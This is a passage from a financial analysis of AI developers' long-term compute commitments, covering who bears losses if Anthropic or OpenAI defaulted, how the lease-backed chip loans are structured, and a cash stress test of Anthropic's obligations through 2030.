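Court cases are slow compared with the life of a chip. Hemlock's suit against SolarWorld took about four and a half years from filing to the appeal ruling, nearly as long as a typical chip lease. By the time a court ruled on a disputed lease, the chips might be two or three generations old. Both sides would have a strong reason to settle early, while the supplier could still lease the chips to someone else.

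## Who else loses money if an AI developer cannot pay?

Most companies that supply compute to AI developers borrow to build it, and lenders provide the money because a developer has signed a contract. In the largest deals, a chip maker has also promised to cover part of the lenders' losses. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped paying, its suppliers would lose revenue first, but lenders and guarantors could lose far more.

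### Suppliers with a few large customers

Cape Fear Advisors compared suppliers' contracted sales with their revenue in the last full year.

| Supplier | Contracted sales | Last full year's revenue | Ratio | Main AI customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | $103.4 billion | $33.0 million | 3,133 | Microsoft and Anthropic |
| SB Energy | $439 billion | $213.5 million | 2,057 | OpenAI |
| Oracle | $664 billion | $67.4 billion | 9.9 | OpenAI, according to press reports |

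A ratio in the thousands mostly means that the supplier has signed contracts but hasn't built much yet, so it has little revenue. Only $2.6 billion of Nscale's contracts were active at the end of August. SB Energy, SoftBank's data-centre and power developer, expects to record about $1 billion of its $439 billion backlog as revenue within 24 months, and its prospectus calls the backlog "a hypothetical estimate".

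If Anthropic failed this winter, Nscale would lose a customer for a site it has barely started. The first two gigawatts of the West Virginia campus should open in 2028, according to 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses certain milestones. Dina (2026) reports in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that the campus needs at least $30 billion more. A failure in late 2028 would be much worse, because Nscale would have spent that money and collected very little rent. A supplier and its lenders stand to lose the most when the building is finished, and less as the rent comes in.

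Nscale has little money of its own to absorb a loss. It lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, and its cost of revenue alone was $189.6 million (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Its debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion three months later.

Oracle's ratio is far lower, but the company is already spending. In the quarter to August, it spent $5 billion more on expansion than the $23 billion of cash its operations brought in, and it sold $20 billion of new shares, according to Oracle (2026). If Oracle's $664 billion of remaining performance obligations includes all of the reported $300 billion OpenAI contract, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the total. That contract would average $60 billion a year, while Oracle expects total revenue of at least $90 billion in its 2027 financial year.

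Oracle told investors that customers had prepaid or would bring their own hardware for $75 billion of its contracts, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. Oracle has less of its own money at stake on those contracts, which make up about 11% of its backlog.

Microsoft has been CoreWeave's biggest customer, supplying about 67% of its revenue in 2025, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026). Microsoft also supplied about 73% of Nscale's revenue. Microsoft is very unlikely to go bankrupt, so the main risk for these suppliers is that it won't renew its contracts. CoreWeave's order book had become less concentrated by the end of 2025, partly because of OpenAI contracts worth up to $22.4 billion. This doesn't necessarily make CoreWeave safer, because it now relies less on Microsoft's credit and more on OpenAI's.

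Suppliers have so far found new customers to replace AI developers that withdrew. OpenAI left two Nscale projects in April 2026, one in Norway and one in Britain. Microsoft took over the Norwegian project, and Google plans to replace OpenAI at the British one. But few companies could serve as replacements. The Next Web (2026) reported that Microsoft and Google had both turned down the Nscale capacity that Anthropic then took for $45 billion.

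### Borrowing against Anthropic's lease

AI XPV Platform, the special-purpose vehicle that leases Google's TPU chips to Anthropic, works like this:

1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease on racks that haven't arrived.
2. Investors commit $34.5 billion of loans against the lease. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with about $24 billion due out by summer 2027, so the debt doesn't run far ahead of the chips that secure it.
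3. The vehicle buys the racks and repays the loans out of Anthropic's rent, so the chip suppliers get their money years before Anthropic has finished paying.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the racks. The lenders share the proceeds in a fixed order, and Broadcom makes up part of any shortfall.

The loans come in three classes. The $6 billion A1 class pays one percentage point more than US Treasury bonds, the $24 billion A2 class pays 5.75%, and the $4.5 billion B class pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise covers A1 and A2, up to a reported $29 billion. B lenders have no such promise, and they get nothing from a sale until the others are repaid.

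Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. The result would depend on what the racks fetched.

| Sale of the racks raises | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

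(The table leaves out the vehicle's shareholders, who would lose their money before any lender did.)

These losses are close to the worst case, since Anthropic will be repaying the early loans while the last racks are still arriving. But in most rows, Broadcom loses more than everyone else combined. Its promise mainly lowers the cost of borrowing. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap in interest rates between A2 and B as the most the promise could be worth to A2 lenders, because they are also repaid before B lenders. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year.

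The lenders include global banks and funds managed by Apollo and Blackstone. Other investors took about half the debt, according to Quartz (2026), so the B lenders' losses from a default would fall on a fairly wide group.

A much larger deal followed in October. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a second vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. The banks are arranging the first-lien loans, which have the first claim on the chips, and Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien loans. Broadcom supports an amount equal to the first-lien loans but hasn't said how large they are. If the split between first-lien and second-lien loans is the same as in the earlier deal, this support would add about $55 billion to Broadcom's $29 billion.

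The rating agency S&P called Broadcom's promise in the June deal a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. The same report said Broadcom might eventually support $700 billion of chip purchases. Apollo has said the platform should finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, so Broadcom could have to pay on both developers' leases in the same slump.

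Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent. Adding that amount to the guarantees would overstate Broadcom's possible loss, because rent that reaches the vehicle reduces the debt Broadcom has guaranteed. If Anthropic's finances worsened gradually, Broadcom would probably have less guaranteed debt to cover but hold more of Anthropic's notes.

The loans on the buildings depend on rent from Fluidstack, with Google as guarantor. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google's guarantee on each building starts only when the lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction, which may be one reason the debt pays 7.75% interest.

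### How much lenders will advance

The size of a chip loan depends more on the customer's contract than on the chips. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*, explain that lenders heavily discount GPUs as collateral because they lose value quickly. Lenders instead assess the credit of whoever rents from the neocloud. According to Nishball and colleagues, CoreWeave paid 5.9% on an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta's contract, while its unsecured five-year bonds yield about 10%.

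Lenders check the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a project generates in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. Nishball and colleagues found that banks want a ratio of at least 1.3 for clusters with Nvidia's support, and that this usually lets the owner borrow 70% to 80% of the cost.

Suppose a neocloud buys a $1 billion cluster and rents it out for five years at $300 million a year. Running it costs $60 million a year, which leaves $240 million. If that income must be 1.3 times the debt payments, the neocloud can pay lenders $240 million / 1.3, or about $185 million a year. At 6% interest, five yearly payments of that size would repay a loan of about $778 million. The owner puts in the other $222 million and keeps about $55 million a year after debt payments.

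After two years, the lender is still owed about $493 million. If the neocloud fails, the lender can take control of the vehicle and keep collecting the customer's rent. But if the customer fails, the lender loses the rent that was its real security and has to find another renter.

With a ratio of 1.3, the cash can fall 23% before it no longer covers the debt payments, which in this example means a rent about 18% lower. If the new renter paid 44% less, the same drop as in one-year H100 rents between early 2023 and October 2025, the cluster would generate $108 million a year after costs, and its last three years of cash would be worth about $290 million to the lender. The lender would lose roughly $200 million, or 40% of the outstanding debt, unless the chips kept earning after the original five years.

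The timing of a default is therefore very important. At the rents of autumn 2026, a lender could probably find a new renter and lose nothing. But a large developer is more likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and its own chips would then come onto the market.

The borrower often draws the money in stages here too. Nscale has a loan of up to $1.2 billion to refit a site in Madison, North Carolina, and pay for its GPUs and networking.

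### Nvidia's price floor

Nvidia guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income so they can borrow without a well-known customer. The agreement typically lasts six years and sets a price for each year, and Nvidia will rent the chips at that price if nobody else will. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above that price.

Nishball and colleagues give an example with a floor of $3.68 per GPU-hour in the first year. If the neocloud rents the chip out for $6.75, Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 above the floor, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. If the neocloud had to rent to Nvidia throughout, it would make roughly no profit but could still pay its lenders.

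Nvidia bears the loss when rents collapse. The floor in the example averages $2.36 an hour per chip over six years. If the market price were $1.50 in a year when the floor was at that average, Nvidia would overpay by $0.86 an hour per chip, or about $750 million a year on 100,000 chips. It could use the chips itself, but it would be paying neoclouds in a year when its chip sales were probably weak.

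These floors are mostly for clusters that serve smaller customers, such as start-ups, but a default by Anthropic or OpenAI could still trigger them. The defaulting company's suppliers would have to find new renters for hundreds of thousands of chips, and rents could fall below the floor even for neoclouds that had never dealt with that company.

Nvidia has other money at stake in its customers. It supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, according to 李, and has committed $2 billion to Nscale's convertible financing, which can turn into shares.

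### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Google and Amazon both sell computing to Anthropic and finance it. Zinner sets out the terms from the October prospectus. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more through December 2030. The additional financing depends on revenue targets and on conditions in Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies, and it shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the stock market listing. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility of this kind that expires thirty months after the listing, which would be May 2029.

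Neither line would help Anthropic much in a slump. Google can defer its funding if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would most need the money. Amazon provides its funding as capacity arrives, so it helps with growth but not with years of idle machines.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, it can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Bankruptcy law generally allows this kind of set-off, so Amazon could recover some of its loans in full while other unsecured lenders received only a fraction of what they were owed.

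OpenAI has financial ties to several of its suppliers. Microsoft, a large shareholder, received about 81% of OpenAI's spending on cost of revenue in 2025. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its Amazon cloud contract. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price hits certain targets. SoftBank is a shareholder, a customer, and the owner of the company building OpenAI's largest campus.

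Suppliers may be financing AI developers for an ordinary reason. Makers of aircraft and heavy machinery have long helped customers pay, because customers need the equipment before they can earn anything. Cape Fear Advisors makes the same point about capital-intensive industries in general. A more worrying possibility is that the suppliers are funding their own sales, in which case their growing revenue is weak evidence that anyone outside these deals wants the product.

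Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's services. If those services cost $6 billion to provide, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and $4 billion of profit. If the developer then fails, the cloud company writes off its $10 billion stake, for a net loss of $6 billion. The risk of that loss gives it a reason to choose its customers carefully, but it reports profits for a few years before it records the loss.

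The risk depends partly on how much of a developer's compute spending its suppliers fund. Google and Amazon have invested $15 billion in Anthropic in 2026 and may add $35 billion. The full $50 billion would be a little over a fifth of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with them, and the rest has to come from customers and other investors. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion was already enough to cover its compute bill of $9.9 billion.

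Only about 9% of OpenAI's $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025 came from Microsoft and SoftBank, so most of its sales were to outsiders. But its costs were $34 billion, and investors, some of whom were also its suppliers, had to cover most of the difference. At that stage, OpenAI could keep buying compute only as long as investors kept putting money in.

The Broadcom vehicles fall somewhere in between. Outside lenders provide the cash, which looks like ordinary finance, and Broadcom has a lot to lose if it misjudges Anthropic. But Broadcom earns its money when it sells the chips, and any loss comes later, so it has a reason to be optimistic. The A1 and A2 lenders rely mostly on Broadcom's credit. The real test of Anthropic's credit came from the B lenders, who provided 13% of the money.

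During the telecom boom around 2000, Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new phone companies to help them buy equipment. When those customers failed, the equipment makers lost the loans and the future sales. Amazon would face the same problem if Anthropic failed, and would also have to reverse gains it has already reported. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon raised the value of its private-company shares by $12.3 billion, mostly because of Anthropic.

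### October 8, 2026

On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. They had expected about $70 billion. CNBC reported during the day that shares in CoreWeave were down 8%, Oracle, Intel and Super Micro 6%, AMD and Broadcom 5%, and Nvidia 3%. The Nasdaq closed down 1.25%, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026), or 1.4%, according to 鲍's *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*. US technology futures rebounded the next day.

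Anthropic counts what customers spend on its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own revenue. Investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable, and the scaled-up figure spread without that explanation, so the apparent $20 billion drop was not a loss of sales. The new documents also gave a lower figure for the end of July, about $30 billion instead of about $40 billion. Growth over the two months was therefore about 67%, not far below the 75% that the old figures implied.

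The episode is decent evidence that investors value CoreWeave and Oracle partly on OpenAI's prospects, but weaker evidence about who would lose money in a default. The biggest share-price falls 鲍 lists were at two makers of optical parts, Applied Optoelectronics (13%) and Coherent (nearly 10%), so investors seem to have been selling AI shares in general. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI hadn't missed a payment or changed a contract. Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of OpenAI in the filings that the seven companies in CNBC's count made on October 8 and 9.

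Lower share prices can still hurt a supplier that has to raise money to finish building. SB Energy had already postponed its stock market launch in September, reportedly because investors wouldn't accept the $50 billion valuation it wanted. In mid-November, Nscale still hadn't set a price for its shares and had yet to find most of the money for Anthropic's campus.

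## How do investors and regulators judge whether a developer can meet its commitments?

An AI developer can fail to pay its suppliers even while its sales are growing, because its bills may grow faster. Its fragility depends on how large a shortfall in revenue or new funding would leave it unable to pay what falls due. A developer that would default after missing its sales forecast by 10% is much more fragile than one that could miss by half and still pay.

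No American regulator checks whether an AI developer can meet its commitments the way bank supervisors check banks. A large bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, but AI developers face no such rule. The SEC only requires listed companies to tell investors what they owe and how they expect to pay it. Investors have to judge those disclosures themselves, usually with a few ratios.

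### The usual ratios

| Measure | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to a year's revenue | 13 | $900.9 billion / $68 billion |
| Cash to payments due within a year | 1.9 before the stock market listing, 3.5 after | $131.9 billion or $249.5 billion / $70.7 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 58 cents | $9.9 billion / $17.0 billion |
| Customers' contracted spending per dollar of commitments | 1.5 cents | $13.8 billion / $900.9 billion |

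The ratio of total commitments to annual revenue is the measure headlines usually imply, and it is the crudest because it ignores when payments are due. A developer that has to pay 13 times its current annual revenue over five years owes an average of 2.6 times that revenue each year, and would fail quickly without enormous growth. Over twenty years, the average falls to 65% of current revenue a year, which is heavy but possible. The ratio also includes contracts the developer may be able to cancel.

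The Financial Times calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need to earn a target return on its $900.9 billion in compute commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). It treated the commitments as about $1 trillion of invested capital that should earn 20% a year after tax, or $200 billion. At a 17% tax rate, that requires $241 billion of operating profit, which at a 40% operating margin requires $602 billion of annual revenue.

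That target is probably much too high as a test of whether Anthropic can pay. Most of the commitments are rent and cloud bills, which companies deduct before calculating operating margin. The calculation counts them as a cost and then adds a 20% return on them. Between late 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic's contracts will cost about $117 billion a year on average. Revenue of about $140 billion a year would cover that and the company's other costs at their third-quarter level. Keeping compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue would take about $200 billion a year.

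The ratio of cash to payments due is a better measure because it compares money Anthropic already has with bills that have a due date. Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its listing then raised more than first announced because the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares. Before fees, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Companies in Anthropic's own supply chain therefore provided about a fifth of the new money.

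This ratio covers only one year, so it misses the increase in payments of about two-thirds after September 2027, to the $117 billion average. Sacra also counts $14.8 billion of unused credit in Anthropic's liquidity, but banks often attach conditions to such credit that a struggling borrower can't meet.

Compute cost per dollar of revenue shows whether a developer's sales are growing faster than its largest expense. By Parekh's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third. But the ratio includes only machines that have already arrived. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, the $70.7 billion due over the following year would come to $1.04 per dollar of revenue. The ratio also combines compute for research with compute for serving customers, so it can rise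 because a developer is losing business or because it has chosen to run more experiments.

Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, has the same weakness. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put Anthropic's free cash flow at about $3.45 billion for the first half of 2026. That is healthy for a company growing so fast, but most of the machines Anthropic has promised to rent hadn't been delivered yet.

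Investors also compare developers by how much revenue they earn relative to the money they raise. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a capital efficiency ratio of 0.37 and OpenAI 0.16, apparently by dividing annualised revenue by capital raised. This ratio counts unspent money as if the company had used it, and Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

### Customers who can leave

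Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $26.3 billion, from customers who pay for what they use. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Herrera and Kahn found that many of the business contracts let customers spend less or leave at short notice.

Anthropic's remaining performance obligations, the amount customers have firmly promised to buy, rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. The 28% increase in one quarter suggests that the effort to sign customers to multi-year minimums is working. But $13.8 billion is less than two and a half months of revenue at the third-quarter pace and about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers within a year.

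Anthropic's commitments also extend further into the future than those of its usage-based customers. The average dollar Anthropic has committed falls due in about seven years if the payments after 2030 are spread evenly, or nearer five if most of them come in the early 2030s. A customer on usage-based terms has committed to almost nothing beyond this month's bill.

Banks face a similar mismatch, because depositors can withdraw money that the bank has lent out for decades. Deposit insurance gives most depositors little reason to withdraw in a panic. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, have a reason to leave if a competitor releases a better or cheaper model, and many already have accounts with several developers.

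A mismatch between long-term commitments and short-term revenue isn't always dangerous. Supermarkets can sign long leases without any promise that shoppers will return because people buy roughly the same amount of food every year. AI spending has been far less steady, although so far most of the surprises have been good for Anthropic.

Anthropic also depends on large customers, though less than many of its suppliers depend on theirs. In the first nine months of 2026, its five biggest customers produced about 25% of revenue, and none reached 10%. In the third quarter, the five produced 21%. If all five left, Anthropic would lose about $14 billion a year.

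Some customers may leave for reasons that have little to do with price. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The coding company Cursor has built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Anthropic may also turn some customers away. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms.

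Longer customer contracts would help, but Anthropic would need about $117 billion a year in minimum payments from customers to match its average payments from late 2027 to 2030. That is more than eight times the total customers had promised by September for all years combined. Anthropic would probably also have to offer discounts to get these contracts, and some customers might fail or renegotiate in a slump.

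### A stress test for Anthropic

The ratios can't show when the money would run out, but Anthropic has disclosed enough to make a rough estimate. The estimate below runs from October 2026 to December 2030 and makes these assumptions:

- Anthropic starts with $249.5 billion. This is its cash and short-term investments on September 30 plus the $117.6 billion it raised in November, before fees.
- It pays for compute on the schedule in the November 10 amendment, which is $70.7 billion in the first year and $380.9 billion over the following 39 months. The second amount is spread evenly, at $117.2 billion a year.
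- If it grows, it buys extra compute when necessary, so that its compute bill is never below 58% of a year's revenue.
- Its other costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, without the donation charges. They stay at a third of revenue as it grows, and they don't fall if it shrinks.
- Revenue starts from the third quarter's $17.0 billion and changes at a steady rate each quarter, except in the case where it drops at once. Customers pay promptly.
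- Every supplier delivers on time, and nobody cancels anything.
- Anthropic pays no tax, buys no equipment, earns no interest and raises no more money. It doesn't use its credit line, Broadcom's offer to accept notes for rent, or the further funding that Google and Amazon have offered.

In the flat case, for example, Anthropic takes in $67.8 billion in the first year and spends $70.7 billion on compute and $22.6 billion on other costs, so its cash falls by $25.5 billion.

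| Revenue after September 2026 | Cash, Sept 2027 | Sept 2028 | Sept 2029 | Sept 2030 | Dec 2030 | When cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops by 25% and stays there | $207bn | $118bn | $29bn | −$60bn | −$82bn | early 2030 |
| Stays flat | $224bn | $152bn | $80bn | $8bn | −$10bn | late 2030 |
| Grows 50% a year | $237bn | $208bn | $223bn | $248bn | $256bn | not by the end of 2030 |
| Doubles every year | $250bn | $268bn | $304bn | $376bn | $403bn | not by the end of 2030 |

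If its revenue stays flat, Anthropic would be about $10 billion short at the end of 2030. The shortfall would be about $50 billion if the calculation included only the money from the first-announced share sale, and not the extra shares or the private sale.

To pay everything due by the end of 2030, Anthropic needs revenue to average about $70 billion a year, assuming it holds its other costs steady. It reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion for October. On these assumptions, revenue could fall about 13% from that level and stay there for four years without causing a default. That margin is fairly narrow for a company whose largest customers can leave, but it would matter only if revenue stopped growing.

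Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, a pace that would more than double revenue every year if it continued. The slower of Cape Fear Advisors' two scenarios for the next four quarters puts revenue at $81.7 billion, which is between the flat case and 50% growth.

Without investors' money from the listing, Anthropic would run out of cash in the spring of 2029 if its revenue stayed flat, about 20 months sooner than with that money.

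Some of the assumptions are too harsh. Other costs include roughly $1.1 billion a quarter of share-based pay, which doesn't use cash. That is probably the main reason this method gives $1.4 billion for the third quarter, when Anthropic's operations brought in about $2.7 billion of cash. Leaving out share-based pay would add about $19 billion over the period, enough to turn the flat case positive. Giving SpaceX notice in early 2027 could save roughly another $50 billion, if the schedule includes the SpaceX contracts at full value.

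Other assumptions are too optimistic. The schedule leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value. If half of that fell due before 2031, the gap in the flat case would grow to between $85 billion and $98 billion. The table also stops at 2030, with about $449 billion still to be paid after that.

The most generous assumption is that Anthropic signs no more long contracts, since its commitments have so far grown about as fast as its revenue. If it grew 50% a year for two years, kept its commitments at the same multiple of revenue, and then stopped growing in September 2028, it would have $208 billion in cash and revenue of about $153 billion a year. If the payment schedule had the same shape as today's, it would owe about $159 billion in the next year and then $264 billion a year. Its cash would run out around September 2030, slightly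 earlier than if it had never grown, so growth makes a developer safer only if its commitments grow more slowly than its revenue.

### What OpenAI's projections require

Outsiders can't build the same table for OpenAI because it hasn't published a payment schedule. The best substitute is its July 2026 presentation, which Stan summarises. OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Over that period, it expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and to have negative free cash flow of $278 billion.

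If OpenAI's revenue reached its forecast of $105 billion in 2027 and then grew at a steady rate to $350 billion, it would total about $880 billion over the five years, slightly more than the $856 billion compute bill. If OpenAI pays the whole bill, its revenue and projected cash burn would leave about $300 billion, an average of about $60 billion a year, for everything else, including staff, marketing and the share of revenue it owes to partners. If partners bear some of the bill, as Stan suggests, OpenAI could spend more on other things and still match its forecast.

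The plan works only if revenue grows almost tenfold in four years while other costs stay within that budget. Investors also have to supply most of the $278 billion, nearly a third of it by the end of 2027, and suppliers have to keep borrowing to build the data centres.

If OpenAI's revenue were 20% below plan every year from 2027 to 2030, about the same percentage shortfall as in late 2026, it would bring in about $169 billion less than planned. Without spending cuts, its cash burn would rise to about $447 billion. OpenAI could cut some spending, particularly on capacity it has planned but not yet ordered.

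Gradient Flow summarises a sceptical analysis that reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates that OpenAI will have about $375 billion of compute costs from 2026 to 2030 that its revenue can't cover, and will need $400 billion to $500 billion of outside funding in total. Without new capital, OpenAI would run out of cash in the first quarter of 2027. The analysis also estimates that committed compute would peak at more than 200% of revenue in 2027.

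That last figure is probably out of date. According to the analysis, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 217% a year from 2025 to equal its compute spending. If that means equal by 2027, compute spending that year would be about $131 billion, or about 125% of the newer revenue forecast of $105 billion. If revenue stayed at its November 2026 level of $50 billion, compute spending would be about 260% of revenue.

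Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments depends mostly on how far its revenue could fall, because it already holds the money to cover several years of shortfalls. OpenAI needs new funding even if its sales go to plan, so it could be in trouble as soon as investors lose interest. It has been good at raising money so far, and some of its suppliers have strong reasons to keep it in business.

### Rating agencies and central banks

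Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debt, and they define debt more broadly than accountants do. S&P and Moody's generally add a company's reported lease liabilities to its borrowing when they calculate its debt. They can also count a guarantee of someone else's debt, as S&P did when it called Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders debt-like.

A developer's reported liabilities don't include pending leases or minimum cloud spending commitments, although analysts can allow for them when they judge the company.

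Rating agencies have also assessed developers indirectly, because a supplier's credit rating depends partly on whether its customers can pay. Moody's warned in September 2025 that Oracle's large new contracts depended on a small number of AI companies. It already had a negative outlook on Oracle's rating, meaning that a downgrade was possible.

Central banks and international bodies have mostly examined how an AI slump would affect the rest of the economy. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had grown and that AI companies' share prices looked stretched. Its Financial Stability Report that December cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the big technology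 companies' own cash flow, mostly as borrowing.

The International Monetary Fund was less worried that autumn. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the boom could end in a bust like the dot-com crash but probably wouldn't cause a systemic crisis, because companies weren't paying for it with debt. Shareholders would lose money in a bust, but banks would mostly avoid losses.

That argument has become weaker because borrowed money now pays for much of the equipment that Anthropic rents. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing one part of Anthropic's expansion, and found that lenders had arranged much of it before the company's revenue began to rise sharply in 2026.

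The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reported in *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. The funds charged these companies about the same interest rates as other borrowers, while share prices implied that AI companies would earn exceptional profits. The BIS concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the rewards.

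The US Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2025 included a survey in which market participants listed a loss of enthusiasm for AI among the main risks. The survey shows what investors worried about but is little guide to how likely it was. The European Central Bank's more recent estimate of technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments is more useful for judging what they owe, but it covers mainly large companies with other profitable businesses. To judge whether Anthropic could pay its suppliers in 2029, a central bank would have to start from the same prospectus as everyone else.

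### Where optimists and sceptics disagree

Mowshowitz emphasizes the optimists' case for Anthropic. It has barely touched the money it raised, its operations bring in cash, and he thinks it will need more compute than it has ordered. If he is right, the contracts are an advantage, because competitors will have to pay more for the remaining capacity. Anthropic can also use spare chips for research or try to sublet them, and it can cancel some of the capacity.

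Rolfes, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, adds that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it buys from several suppliers. But contracted capacity may not have power or permits yet, and a delay could force Anthropic to turn away customers or pay more for compute elsewhere. The stress test leaves out this risk because it assumes every machine arrives on time.

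Sceptics point out that a handful of companies sign most of the contracts, so one failure would hurt many suppliers. They also doubt that outside funding will continue. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Musk runs a competitor to both developers, and a $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips that month shows that some lending continued. Broadcom supported that financing, however, so it doesn't show that lenders would provide as much on Anthropic's credit alone.

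The risk of a price war is harder for optimists to answer. If Anthropic had to cut its average price by 25% to keep its customers, and they didn't use more, its results would match the worst row of the stress test, while its suppliers would charge the same as before. Lower prices usually increase usage, but serving that usage takes compute.

Much of this disagreement is about the future, but some is about facts the companies already know, such as how much Anthropic can cancel. Tully found that 70% of a $630 billion group of contracts was non-cancellable, and estimates of the non-cancellable share of the full $900.9 billion run from about half to two-thirds. The exact terms of the conditional contracts would settle the question.

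Investors also can't tell what Anthropic used its $5.0 billion of short-term compute for, because the published compute bill for the third quarter doesn't show it. If customers needed that compute, Anthropic was short of capacity that quarter and the long contracts look sensible. If much of it went to research that could have waited, the shortage was partly Anthropic's choice.

Investors and regulators may learn more in early 2027, when Anthropic can first give SpaceX notice. If Anthropic gives notice as its cheaper long-term capacity arrives, it will only be replacing short-term compute as planned. Notice before that capacity arrives would probably mean Anthropic has more compute than it needs.

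## How can the risk be reduced or passed on?

A developer can reduce the risk of a long compute contract by signing for parts of it later, paying for the right to change it, or finding someone else to bear part of the loss. Guarantees like Broadcom's protect lenders from part of the loss, but the developer still owes the rent.

### Signing in stages

Anthropic reserves buildings before it orders chips. A gigawatt-scale building takes longer to finish than chips take to arrive, so Anthropic can wait 6 to 24 months after signing for a building before it has to order the chips.

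Waiting to commit to chips is valuable because they are most of the cost. On Epoch AI's loan figures, repaying the debt on a gigawatt of buildings over ten years at 7.75%, the rate at Lake Mariner, takes about $1.6 billion a year. Repaying the loans on the chips to fill them over five years at 6% takes about $8.2 billion a year. If demand disappoints, a developer that waited pays for empty buildings, which cost about a sixth as much as buildings full of idle chips. Actual rents would be higher because the owners also want a profit.

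Waiting can also be expensive. B200 rents on Ornn's index more than doubled between early March and late April 2026, so a developer that delayed an order over those two months would have faced a much higher price.

The large cloud companies say they too can delay spending. In a July 2026 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Chris Bryant reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company could slow its chip purchases if demand weakened. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital".

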